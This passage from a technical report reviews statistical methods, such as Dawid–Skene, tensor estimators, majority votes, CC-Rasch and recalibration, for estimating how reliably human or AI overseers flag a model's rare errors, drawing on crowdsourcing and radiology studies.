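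Estimated base rates can be inaccurate even when the estimated error rates are close to the true ones. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on two classifiers of breast tumours. For one classifier, the method estimated the two error rates at 10.1% and 45.3%, against true rates of 13.2% and 45.1%. But it estimated the prevalence in the two groups at 81.9% and 3.5%, when the true figures were 63.5% and 12.2%.

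### How rarity weakens the signal

If overseers err independently, they have only one reason to flag the same output more often than coincidence would produce, which is that both respond to real errors. The covariance of their flags measures this excess. Two overseers both flag an output with probability

x·s₁s₂ + (1 − x)·f₁f₂.

If their flags were unrelated, the probability would be the product of their separate flag rates:

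[x·s₁ + (1 − x)·f₁] · [x·s₂ + (1 − x)·f₂].

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves x(1 − x)(s₁s₂ − s₁f₂ − f₁s₂ + f₁f₂), which factorises:

covariance = x(1 − x)(s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂).

Each bracket is one overseer's Youden's J. In the running example, two overseers flag the same output about 81 times in 10,000, compared with 17 if their verdicts were independent. The excess of 64 in 10,000 is a covariance of 0.0064 (0.02 × 0.98 × 0.57²). At a base rate of 50%, the same overseers would have a covariance of 0.081, about thirteen times as large.

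Random variation in the estimate also shrinks when errors are rare, but by less than the signal does. If two overseers judge the same 100 outputs, the standard error of their covariance is about 0.023 at a 50% base rate and 0.008 at 2%. The signal is 3.6 times the standard error at 50%. At 2% it is smaller than the standard error, and the analyst would need about 22 times as many shared outputs to reach the same ratio as at 50%.

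### Working back from covariances to error rates

The formula suggests a way to estimate reliability without EM. Write vⱼ for √(x(1 − x)) times overseer j's Youden's J, so that the covariance of overseers 1 and 2 is v₁v₂. With three overseers,

v₁² = cov₁₂ · cov₁₃ / cov₂₃.

With more overseers, the analyst can arrange all the covariances in a matrix whose off-diagonal entries are products vⱼvₖ. Such a matrix has rank one apart from its diagonal, and spectral methods recover the v's from its main eigenvector. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, then convert these into error rates. In the present notation, with yⱼ for the share of outputs that overseer j flags, their formulas are

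sⱼ = yⱼ + vⱼ·√((1 − x)/x)

fⱼ = yⱼ − vⱼ·√(x/(1 − x)).

At a base rate of 2%, the first square root is 7 and the second is 1/7. Any error in vⱼ is therefore multiplied by 7 in the estimated sensitivity and divided by 7 in the estimated false-alarm rate.

These formulas need the base rate x, and pairs of overseers cannot supply it, however many pairs there are. A different x simply gives a different sensitivity and false-alarm rate for the same yⱼ and vⱼ, as in the table above. Jaffe and colleagues therefore look at overseers three at a time. Take each overseer's flag (1 or 0) minus that overseer's flag rate, multiply the three results, and average over all outputs. The answer is x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) times the three overseers' J's. Dividing by v₁v₂v₃ cancels the J's and leaves

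(1 − 2x)/√(x(1 − x)).

In the running example, this ratio is 6.86, which corresponds only to a base rate of 2%. A table of such three-way averages is a tensor, which gives tensor methods their name.

Jaffe and colleagues also offer an alternative that tries many possible base rates, works out the error rates each one implies, and keeps the base rate that makes the verdicts most probable. It was more accurate in their simulations, but it requires all overseers to err independently, whereas the tensor method requires this only within each group of three. Jaffe and colleagues prove that both methods' estimates converge on the true values. The tensor method's estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs, and knowing the true labels would not improve this rate. The proof for the alternative excludes base rates very close to 0 or 1, where the formulas become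 unstable. The most uneven class split in the simulations was 80% to 20%, much less extreme than the 98% to 2% split in the running example.

Simpler estimators use raw agreement instead of covariance. Kong, Mandal and colleagues (2023), in *A Provably Improved Algorithm for Crowdsourcing with Hard and Easy Tasks*, analyse one that gives each worker a single accuracy on each type of task, assuming that the two true labels are equally common. In the running example, it would estimate each overseer's accuracy at about 96.5%. Overseers agree mostly because they both approve correct work, so raw agreement contains almost no information about how many errors they catch.

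In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) avoid three-way averages, which take more data to estimate reliably. To make up for the lost information, they assume that for every class, some annotator almost never applies that label wrongly. If such an annotator calls an output an error, it almost certainly is one, so another annotator's verdicts on those outputs reveal that second annotator's sensitivity. Annotators don't have to label every output, as long as enough pairs of annotators label some of the same ones.

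This assumption is hard to meet when errors are rare. The overseers in the running example rarely flag correct outputs, yet 71% of their flags are wrong. One overseer flags 20% of the outputs that another has flagged, so the simplest version of the method would estimate a sensitivity of 20% instead of the true 60%. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a slower algorithm for groups with no highly reliable annotator. The error bound for their simple method also grows when annotators rarely use one of the labels.

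### How many outputs an overseer must judge

Suppose the analyst knows the true label of every output, and the model errs on 2% of them. An overseer who judges 100 outputs sees two errors on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. With two errors, an estimate of a 60% sensitivity has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/2), or about 0.35. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires 0.24/0.05² = 96 errors, which means judging about 4,800 outputs. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate, since 98 correct outputs already give a standard error of 0.017 if the rate is about 3%.

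Not knowing the truth makes this worse. Walter and Irwig analyse the verdicts of three radiologists who each looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Their model estimated that 5.4% of the workers had it, or about 91 men, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases, with standard errors of 0.11, 0.17 and 0.12. If the 91 cases had been known, the standard errors would have been 0.04 to 0.05. Not knowing them therefore reduced precision as much as shrinking the sample by a factor of six to twelve. It had little effect on the precision of the false-alarm rates, whose standard errors were 0.003 to 0.005. As in the running example, scoring against a majority vote would have made the radiologists look more accurate, with miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%.

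A better algorithm cannot remove this limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, prove that for any method, the squared error in an overseer's confusion matrix is at least of order

1/(πⱼ · w · n),

where n is the number of items, πⱼ is the share that overseer j labels and w is the share that belong to the class in question. The product πⱼ·w·n is the number of items of that class that the overseer has judged. For an error rate among true errors, this is the count that was two in the example above.

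Their method comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. It sorts the overseers into three groups, uses a tensor to get rough confusion matrices for any number of classes, and then runs EM starting from those matrices. The guarantee for the rough estimates requires a number of items that grows at least as fast as 1/w², so moving from a 50% base rate to 2% multiplies it by at least 625. That many items is sufficient, but the method may work with fewer. The bound for the one-coin model does not depend on w, because each overseer has a single accuracy, which can be estimated from the common class and applied to the rare one. In the running example, the one-coin model would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

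### How EM loses the rare class

EM can also fail when the verdicts contain enough information. If it starts with each overseer's sensitivity equal to their false-alarm rate, it gives every output the same probability of being an error and never separates the classes. Starting from a majority vote, as is usual, avoids this and seems good enough when the classes are balanced. In simulations with equally common labels, where each worker labelled a fifth of the tasks, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that EM had an error rate of 7.65% when started from a majority vote and 7.64% when started from their tensor method.

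Starting EM from a majority vote is riskier when errors are rare. If the three overseers in the running example judge a batch of 100 outputs, there is a 21% chance that no output gets two flags. EM then starts with a base rate of zero, and the estimate stays at zero because each output's probability of error is proportional to the base rate.

Suppose instead that one output gets two flags, from overseers 1 and 2, while each overseer flags three other outputs alone and 90 get no flags. The majority vote identifies one error. From that single output, the first M-step estimates a sensitivity of 100% for overseers 1 and 2 and zero for overseer 3. These values are also permanent. If overseer 1 never misses an error, then every output that overseer 1 cleared must be correct, so no later round can find a miss. EM settles on a base rate of 0.9%.

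### What priors and pooling add

A prior prevents these dead ends. With the earlier prior of three catches and two misses, EM on the same batch gives sensitivities of about 62%, 62% and 51%. These are much nearer the true 60%, but mainly because the prior's average is 60%. A batch with one or two errors can hardly correct a wrong prior. With only two overseers, even unlimited verdicts could not fully correct it, because several sets of error rates fit the verdicts equally well and the estimate then depends on the prior.

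Another remedy is to estimate fewer numbers. When AI judges score outputs on a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene has 20 free probabilities for each judge. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order of the scale to reduce this to five numbers, one for how well the judge distinguishes good outputs from bad and four for where the judge places the boundaries between scores. Ahn proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when both models are correct. *AGORA* has no such advantage with plain flags, since both models then have two numbers per judge.

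Pooling treats overseers as alike, and in the fully pooled version that Pullin and colleagues describe, they all share one confusion matrix. If 48 overseers each judged 100 different outputs, they would see about 96 errors in total, enough to estimate the shared catch rate with a standard error of 0.05 if we knew which outputs were wrong. Without that knowledge, some outputs still need three verdicts, because there are three unknowns (the error rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate). Two verdicts can contain zero, one or two flags, which gives only two free frequencies, while three verdicts give three. Pooling also hides differences between overseers. If half catch 90% of errors and half catch 30%, the shared estimate of 60% is wrong for all of them.

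The hierarchical version pulls each user's estimated reliability towards the group average, which is sensible for a typical user. But if a few experts judge outputs alongside many careless users, the model will underestimate the experts' reliability until they have judged enough real errors to distinguish them from the others.

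## Which models find the rare errors that a majority vote misses?

In the running example, a majority vote of the three overseers finds 130 of the 200 errors and raises 26 false alarms. Most of the errors it misses received only one flag. Acting on any single flag would find 187 errors but also raise about 856 false alarms.

| Flags required | Errors found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
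| One | 187 | 856 | 18% | 30% |
| Two (majority vote) | 130 | 26 | 83% | 73% |
| Three | 43 | 0.3 | 99% | 35% |

All three rules use the same verdicts. The Dawid–Skene model estimates that an output with one flag has a 6.5% chance of being wrong, and that estimate is correct here. Whether to act on it is a separate decision, which depends on how much harm a missed error would do. A method can therefore find more errors than a majority vote either by estimating the probabilities better or by acting on lower ones.

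### Setting the threshold by the cost of a miss

Let M be the cost of missing an error and A the cost of a false alarm. Treating an output as an error is worthwhile when its probability p of being wrong satisfies p·M > (1 − p)·A, which rearranges to

p > A/(A + M).

A 50% threshold treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. In the running example, the outputs with exactly one flag include 58 errors and 830 correct outputs, so acting on them is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The outputs with exactly two flags include 86 errors and 26 correct outputs, so acting on those is worthwhile even if a miss is only a third as bad. A majority vote is therefore the best rule whenever a miss is between about 0.3 and 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on outputs that nobody flagged would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 700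 times as bad.

Ratios above 14 are plausible. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a programmer's time and a miss lets a security hole into a product, the analyst should check every flag. But the threshold is useful only if the probabilities are accurate. If the base rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, acting on a single flag would be justified only at a ratio of about 147 or more, and an analyst who still assumed 2% would waste a lot of effort.

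### When a majority vote is already the best rule

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when a majority vote gives the same answers as a 50% threshold on the true probabilities, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes overall. Their main results cover two classes and an odd number of equally reliable annotators. If each annotator has the same error rate on both classes, the majority vote is optimal only when that error rate is lower than the share of the rarer class. If the model errs on 2% of cases, each overseer would have to be wrong less than 2% of the time, however many overseers there are.

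If overseers are more accurate on one class than the other, whether a majority vote is optimal also depends on how many overseers there are. With the running example's error rates, a majority of three is optimal for any base rate between 0.6% and 23%, but a majority of seven is optimal only for base rates below about 0.4%. At a base rate of 2%, three flags out of seven imply an 83% chance of error, but a majority vote requires four. Requiring only three would raise the number of errors found from 142 to 181 and add only about eight false alarms.

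The gains are larger when overseers differ in accuracy. The earlier team has one careful overseer, who catches 90% of errors and flags 0.5% of correct outputs, and two careless ones, who each catch 30% of errors and flag 5% of correct outputs. A majority vote finds 94 of the 200 errors, with 29 false alarms. The Dawid–Skene model with the correct error rates and a 50% threshold always matches the careful overseer's judgment, so it finds 180 errors, with 49 false alarms.

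Adding more overseers helps a majority vote only under certain conditions. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century, shows that a majority of independent voters is almost certain to be right in a large enough group if each voter is right more than half the time. Singer and colleagues prove a version that applies to each class separately. For a given class, let g be the share of annotators who recognise it with a probability above ½ + δ. Let b be the share who recognise it half the time or less, but with a probability of at least U. As the group grows, the majority vote becomes reliable if, for every class,

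g(1 + 2δ) + 2bU > 1.

Halving both sides gives g(½ + δ) + bU > ½, so the condition is that the overseers' average accuracy on that class is above one half. It doesn't depend on the base rate. For instance, if some overseers catch 90% of errors and the rest catch none, the good ones must make up more than about 56% of the group.

Many overseers could fail this condition on errors but judge correct outputs very accurately. Suppose each overseer independently catches 40% of errors and flags 3% of correct outputs. A majority of three would find 35% of the errors, and a majority of 101 would find about 2%. But with 101 overseers, an error would get about 40 flags and a correct output about three, so requiring only 15 flags would find practically every error with almost no false alarms.

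### Fourteen methods on one imbalanced dataset

Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods across five crowdsourced datasets, though not every method suits every dataset. In the product-matching dataset, the most relevant here, 176 workers judged whether the two listings in each of 8,315 pairs described the same product. Each pair received three answers. About 12% of the pairs matched, so a rule that calls every pair different would be about 88% accurate.

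Most of the 14 methods that handle yes-or-no questions were near 90% accurate, so accuracy hardly distinguished them from that rule. F1 for the matching pairs distinguished them much better. Dawid–Skene scored 71.6%, and its extensions LFC, CBCC and BCC scored between 70.1% and 71.5%. The one-coin model ZenCrowd scored 63.6%, GLAD 60.2% and the majority vote 59.1%.

The four best methods all give each worker a full confusion matrix. Zheng and colleagues explain that workers were usually right when two products were different, because one difference settles the question, but less often right when the products were identical, because they had to check that every feature matched. A model with a single accuracy per worker can't represent both accuracies. The running example has the same pattern, with people recognising the common class reliably and often missing the rare one. The explanation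 doesn't carry over directly to overseeing an AI model, though, because a single mistake can prove that an output is wrong.

Using a confusion matrix doesn't guarantee good results. VI-BP also uses one but estimates it with a different approximation, and it scored only 37.4% on F1 and 64.6% on accuracy. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the approximation gets the workers' reliability wrong. When they kept only one of the three answers for each pair, BCC also failed, labelling every pair "different" and so missing every match. With one answer per pair, no two workers judge the same pair, so their answers can't be compared to estimate anyone's reliability.

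The choice of model mattered less when classes were balanced and answers plentiful. One dataset had 1,000 tweets about companies, 53% of them positive, with 20 answers per tweet. On it, Dawid–Skene had an F1 score of 95.7% and the majority vote 92.9%. GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, but this helped little on either dataset, and GLAD took 15 minutes on the product data while Dawid–Skene took under two seconds.

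Zheng and colleagues also tested whether gold labels help. In a qualification test, each worker first answers 20 questions with known answers, and the method uses the results as its starting estimate of that worker's reliability. For the product data, they simulated the test by sampling from each worker's real answers. Dawid–Skene's F1 rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and the largest gain for any method was 2 points. On the tweets, where workers took a real test, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse with the test results than without them.

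This small effect is not surprising, because twenty random product pairs include only two or three true matches, too few to show how often a worker recognises one. If only 2% of items were errors, most overseers would see none in a test of this size. The scores were also only EM's starting point, so its estimates could move away from them. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave the methods the true answers to up to half of the tasks and kept those answers fixed during estimation. Results on the remaining tasks generally improved as more answers were revealed, but only a few methods, including ZenCrowd, improved substantially. Results on the tweets again did not improve significantly.

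### Lowering the vote threshold with PLAT

If overseers lean towards the common class, the simplest remedy is to require fewer votes for the rare one. *Imbalanced Multiple Noisy Labeling for Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Sheng) proposes an algorithm called PLAT (Positive LAbel frequency Threshold) that does this. PLAT estimates from the data what share of annotators must choose the positive label for an item to count as positive, instead of fixing that share at one half. It doesn't require information about the annotators' quality or how common the positive class is.

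This can work in the example with 101 overseers because a histogram of flags per output would have one peak near three and a much smaller one near 40. Any threshold between the peaks would separate the errors from the correct outputs. With three overseers there are only four possible totals, so a threshold on the share of flags can only produce one of the rules in the table above. PLAT also treats all annotators alike, so it would not give one careful overseer more weight than two careless ones.

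### Difficulty and ability for each class

The CC-Rasch (Class-Conditional Rasch) model of Singer and colleagues combines class-dependent reliability, as in Dawid–Skene, with case difficulty, as in GLAD. If case i belongs to class k, the probability that overseer j judges it correctly is

P(right verdict) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αⱼₖ − βᵢₖ)),

where αⱼₖ is the overseer's ability on class k and βᵢₖ is the difficulty that the case would have if it belonged to that class.

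This flexibility requires very many parameters. The running example would have 20,006 abilities and difficulties, estimated from 30,000 verdicts. Singer and colleagues make this manageable by writing each ability as the group's average for that class plus an individual deviation, and each difficulty in the same way. A prior pulls the deviations towards zero. They prove that each M-step has a single best solution, although EM can still stop at a local maximum.

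The first test of CC-Rasch used 3,000 simulated items, with about seven common-class items for each rare one. A quarter of the annotators were good at both classes, a quarter were bad at both, and the other half specialized in one class. As common-class specialists replaced rare-class specialists, the standard methods found fewer rare items, while CC-Rasch's results were more stable.

The paper describes its real-data comparison inconsistently. The abstract gives 33 datasets and the experiments section gives 27. The detailed results list 33, but a dataset of bird photographs appears twice with slightly different figures. The text mentions four strongly imbalanced binary datasets, where the common class is at least three times as large as the rare one, but the averages for this group match eight of the listed datasets. The table below gives those averages. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores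 for the two classes, averaged here over the same eight datasets.

| Method | Minority recall | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GLAD | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PLAT | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

CC-Rasch and PLAT find the most rare cases, and CC-Rasch does so more consistently across datasets. But CC-Rasch has a lower macro F1 than Dawid–Skene on all eight datasets because it raises many more false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is also slightly lower on average. CC-Rasch seems to find more rare cases because its threshold for labeling a case as rare is lower, rather than because it has better information about which cases are rare. Singer and colleagues compare only the methods' final labels, which isn't enough to confirm this. It would be fairer to lower Dawid–Skene's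 threshold until it found as many rare cases as CC-Rasch, and then compare the false alarms.

The trade-off can be large. On the product-matching data, which are among the eight, CC-Rasch raises minority recall from Dawid–Skene's 0.64 to 0.83 but lowers macro F1 from 0.84 to 0.71. The published recall and F1 scores imply roughly the following counts, out of about 1,010 true matches.

| Method | Matches found | False alarms |
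|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 620 | 470 |
| Dawid–Skene | 650 | 150 |
| CC-Rasch | 835 | 1,330 |
| PLAT | 900 | 2,820 |

Dawid–Skene finds slightly more matches than the majority vote and raises about a third as many false alarms, so it would be the better choice however misses are weighed against false alarms. CC-Rasch finds about 190 more matches than Dawid–Skene but raises about six more false alarms for each extra match, so it is the better of the two only if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. PLAT finds more matches than CC-Rasch but raises about 23 more false alarms for each extra match.

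Singer and colleagues also compared CC-Rasch with two methods that learn annotators' reliability from gold labels. On balanced data, one of these, a majority vote weighted using gold labels, found at least about as many members of the rarest class as CC-Rasch. As imbalance increased, CC-Rasch found more than either method. This comparison also uses only recall, so it doesn't show that CC-Rasch can replace gold labels when false alarms matter.

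### Sparse verdicts

Dawid–Skene's advantage in recall can disappear when each item has few answers. On binary datasets with fewer than five answers per item, Singer and colleagues report an average minority recall of 0.69 for the majority vote and 0.68 for Dawid–Skene. GLAD does much worse, at 0.52, while CC-Rasch reaches 0.82 and PLAT 0.87.

These averages match four of the listed datasets, and Dawid–Skene has higher recall than the majority vote on three of them. Its average is lower because of a dataset about loneliness in older adults, where it finds 60% of the rare class and the majority vote finds 80%. Every recall figure for that dataset is a multiple of 20%, which suggests it contains only about five rare cases. The average may therefore depend on a single case. Caution about Dawid–Skene is still reasonable with so few answers, since each annotator has probably seen very few rare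 cases.

Some methods predict the missing answers. *Learning from crowds with sparse and imbalanced annotations* (Shi, Li and Huang, 2022) studied a set of 1,000 training images, of which each worker had labelled about 43 on average. Its method trains a neural network on the images and the workers' labels, then uses it to predict how each worker would have labelled the other images. It adds some of these predictions to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the process.

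Choosing the most confident predictions can greatly reduce accuracy when classes are unequal in size. The network is usually most confident about common classes, so each round adds more examples of them and makes the next network more biased. On the image data, this lowered one network's test accuracy from 84.0% to 71.4%, even though the largest class was less than twice the size of the smallest.

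Shi and colleagues' method, DASC (Distribution Aware Self-training based Crowdsourcing learning), sets a quota for each class that is inversely proportional to its number of predictions, then takes the most confident predictions within each class. With DASC, the same network's accuracy rose to 87.6%. Across three datasets and three types of network, DASC improved accuracy by about 2 to 20 percentage points. It also improved accuracy on six binary tasks where the common class was about four to ten times as large as the rare one.

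DASC needs the content of the items as well as the verdicts, and it is meant to train a classifier for new items, so it is closer to Raykar and colleagues' joint model than to Dawid–Skene. The quotas could also cause problems when errors are very rare. If 98% of the predicted verdicts were "correct" and 2% were flags, the formula would reserve 98% of the places for flags. The method might then have to accept nearly every predicted flag, even those with low confidence. If most of those flags were false, retraining on them would teach the network to raise more false alarms.

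### Many verdicts on each case

A majority vote is hard to beat on accuracy when items have many answers from decent workers. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared it with nine existing methods on 19 datasets, most of which had five or more answers per item. On average, the majority vote was right on 82.0% of items, Dawid–Skene on 83.1%, and BCC, the best of the existing methods, on 83.5%. Only GLAD among the nine was significantly better than the majority vote at the 5% level in a test across datasets.

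Li and colleagues introduced a method that matched BCC's average and beat the majority vote more consistently. It gives each worker a single weight based on a smoothed error rate, with a minimum so that a worker's answers still count after a few early mistakes. They suggest that methods with full confusion matrices did poorly on some datasets because the data had too few answers to estimate every entry, or too few examples of a minority class.

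These results measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to how well a method finds rare classes. Singer and colleagues report recall on many of the same datasets, and the methods differ more in recall than in accuracy. On binary datasets with at least ten answers per item, the majority vote finds 73% of the rarer class on average and Dawid–Skene finds 83%. In one medical dataset with about 13 answers per item, where a quarter of the items belong to the rarer class, the figures are 72% and 90%, and Dawid–Skene also has the higher macro F1. On the bird photographs, which have 39 answers each, the majority vote finds 55% or 56% of the slightly rarer class and Dawid–Skene finds 85%.

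The class-wise jury theorem would predict this. If the average annotator recognises the rare class only about half the time, collecting more answers barely helps a majority vote, but it gives Dawid–Skene more data for learning who is reliable. However, on a spam dataset with 23 answers per item, every method, including CC-Rasch and PLAT, found the same 9.7% of the rarer class.

Collecting many answers on every item is also expensive when most items belong to the common class. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Jamison and Gurevych calculated that if 1% of items are rare, finding one pair of emails from the same conversation costs $16.50, at 3.3 cents per answer and five answers per item. They propose dropping an item as soon as one annotator gives it the common label. On the email data, this reduced the cost to $3.52 and still found 32 of the 34 matching pairs.

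That evaluation was an easier test of the rule than ordinary use would be, because it counted an item as truly rare only if more than 80% of its annotators had chosen the rare label. This excluded most of the items that a single careless annotator would cause the rule to lose. In a second dataset, which matched comments by Wikipedia editors to the edits they described, Jamison and Gurevych found that rare items with split votes were most at risk of being lost, and the five they examined all seemed ambiguous.

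In the running example, suppose one overseer checks all 10,000 outputs, the other two check only the 414 that the first one flags, and the analyst then takes a majority vote. This requires 10,828 verdicts, compared with 30,000 if all three overseers check everything. It finds 101 errors instead of 130, because the other two overseers never see the 80 errors that the first one missed. The number of verdicts per error found falls from 231 to 107, so the rule is an efficient way to collect examples of errors, but a poor way to make sure that few errors remain.

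### How far these tests are from rare model failures

In the eight imbalanced datasets, the rarer class makes up between 5% and 24% of the items. A set of 300 tweets about the weather comes closest to the running example's 2% base rate. It has five possible labels, and the rarest applies to nine tweets (3%), which are too few to rank the methods. With about six answers per tweet, the majority vote found three of the nine, Dawid–Skene found four, and CC-Rasch found six. With 20 answers from a different group of workers, the majority vote found one, and Dawid–Skene and CC-Rasch found two each.

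The false alarms would also matter more if errors were rarer. On the product data, Dawid–Skene wrongly labelled about 2% of the non-matching pairs as matches, and CC-Rasch about 18%. If these rates and the methods' recall stayed the same for a model that makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, Dawid–Skene would find 128 of the errors and raise about 200 false alarms. CC-Rasch would find 165 and raise about 1,780, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be right. In practice, an analyst would refit both methods to the new data, and the methods' estimates would adjust to the lower base rate if the verdicts covered enough real errors to reveal it.

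The rarity of errors is the larger obstacle. The product dataset contains about 1,010 true matches among 8,315 pairs. If 2% of outputs contained errors, overseers would have to check about 50,000 outputs to encounter that many errors. If a type of failure were as rare as the severe flags in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, which occurred in 0.063% of cases, they would have to check about 1.6 million.

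## How do rarity and voluntary feedback bias the verdicts?

The Dawid–Skene model gives each overseer one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate, however common errors are. It also assumes that an output's chance of receiving a verdict doesn't depend on whether the output is wrong. Both assumptions are doubtful when people oversee a model that is usually right. People miss more errors when errors are rare, and users who volunteer feedback choose what to report.

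### People miss more when there is less to find

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Haste probably explains part of it in simple laboratory tasks, since people can catch their own mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last answer.

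The effect also appears in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected them. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

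A change of threshold explains much of this. Suppose an overseer follows the cost rule from the previous section, with M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. In terms of the evidence, the overseer should flag when

P(evidence | error) / P(evidence | correct) > (A/M) · (1 − x)/x.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 49 at a base rate of 2%. So an overseer who becomes more reluctant to flag as errors become rarer may be reasoning sensibly, but their sensitivity and false-alarm rate then change with the base rate.

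Signal detection theory, the standard psychological model of such decisions, puts numbers on this. It assumes that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for correct outputs and a second, higher one for errors, and that the overseer flags everything above a cut-off. In the running example, a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3% imply curves 2.13 standard deviations apart. Suppose the same overseer takes a test in which half of the outputs are wrong, and moves the cut-off to midway between the curves. The test would show a sensitivity of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. An analyst who applied those figures to the real work, where the overseer flags 4.14% of outputs, would estimate the base rate as

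(0.0414 − 0.143)/(0.857 − 0.143) = −14%,

which is impossible. The model doesn't fully explain the mammography results. A shift in the cut-off alone would have reduced false alarms from 27% to about 10%, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic. Fifty healthy cases are too few to be sure.

Fitting Dawid–Skene to verdicts on the real work avoids this mistake, because the estimates then describe overseers at the real base rate, but they go out of date when that rate changes. If a developer reduces a model's error rate from 4% to 2% and the overseers' sensitivity slips from 70% to 60% as a result, the number of errors they catch falls by 57%, so the model seems to have improved more than it has. The prevalence effect is also a problem for Hui and Walter's method, which needs two groups with very different base rates but the same overseer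 error rates.

Overseers may also miss rare kinds of error more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of targets from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. If rarity itself was the cause, overseers could be good at catching a model's common mistakes and still miss most of a rare kind, so a small failure region would get fewer flags than its error rate would suggest.

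Rarity can also lead people to flag more. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the prevalence effect with a tendency to widen the definition of a target once clear examples become scarce. Overseers of a very good model might therefore start to flag trivial flaws. All of this evidence comes from people. An AI judge that sees each output in a fresh conversation can't track how rare errors are, so its threshold for flagging them may not shift in either direction, although its instructions or training could still give it a poor threshold.

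### Why a larger crowd can do worse

If the prevalence effect were random noise, combining verdicts would remove it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on earlier experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Before each block of pictures, the experimenters told the students what share of the cells was cancerous. They gave no feedback during the main part of the experiment.

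When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Epping and colleagues then took majority votes among random groups of one, three, five and seven judgements on each picture. Larger groups missed fewer cancerous cells when 25% or 50% of the cells were cancerous, but missed more when 10% were. When 90% were cancerous, larger groups raised more false alarms.

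This is the same problem as with the large group of insensitive overseers in the previous section. The harm is small just past 50%, since seven people who each independently miss 51.1% would together miss 52.4%. The greater loss is the usual benefit of redundancy, since seven people who each independently miss 30% would together miss only about 13%.

### Balanced feedback and recalibrated probabilities

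Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants again classified blood cells. Two thirds of the images each person saw were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of these were cancerous in every condition. The remaining third had gold labels, so participants learned the right answer after responding, and their scores on these images decided the prizes. The experiment varied whether 20% or 50% of the gold images were cancerous, and whether participants answered yes or no or gave a probability with a slider.

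With balanced gold images, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary work but raised more false alarms. These images also increased the share of cancerous cells among everything a participant saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more cancer.

The probabilities allowed a further correction. People may give probabilities that are systematically too low or too timid, and the gold images reveal by how much. If p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one, Epping and colleagues assume that

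ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = a·ln[p/(1 − p)] + b.

They choose the a and b that make the true answers on the gold images most probable. The constant b shifts every answer's log-odds by the same amount. An a above 1 scales up the log-odds, which makes overly cautious answers more confident. The formula can correct one person's answers or a group's average answer.

The table gives the results on the ordinary work when 20% of the gold images were cancerous. A probability above 50% counts as a verdict of "cancerous".

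| Source of the label | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or raw probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated probability | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, share answering yes | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, average of recalibrated probabilities | about 55% | under 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibrating each person separately made the misses worse. When most cells are healthy, a person with only weak evidence of cancer should give a probability below 50%. Averaging such probabilities also gives a result below 50%, even when people have different reasons for suspicion. Suppose that three people each have a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the cell is cancerous as if it is healthy. With a base rate of 20%, the odds start at 1 to 4, so each person should say 43%.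 Their average is also 43%, so the cell is labeled healthy. The three pieces of evidence together, though, give odds of 27 to 4, or a probability of 87%.

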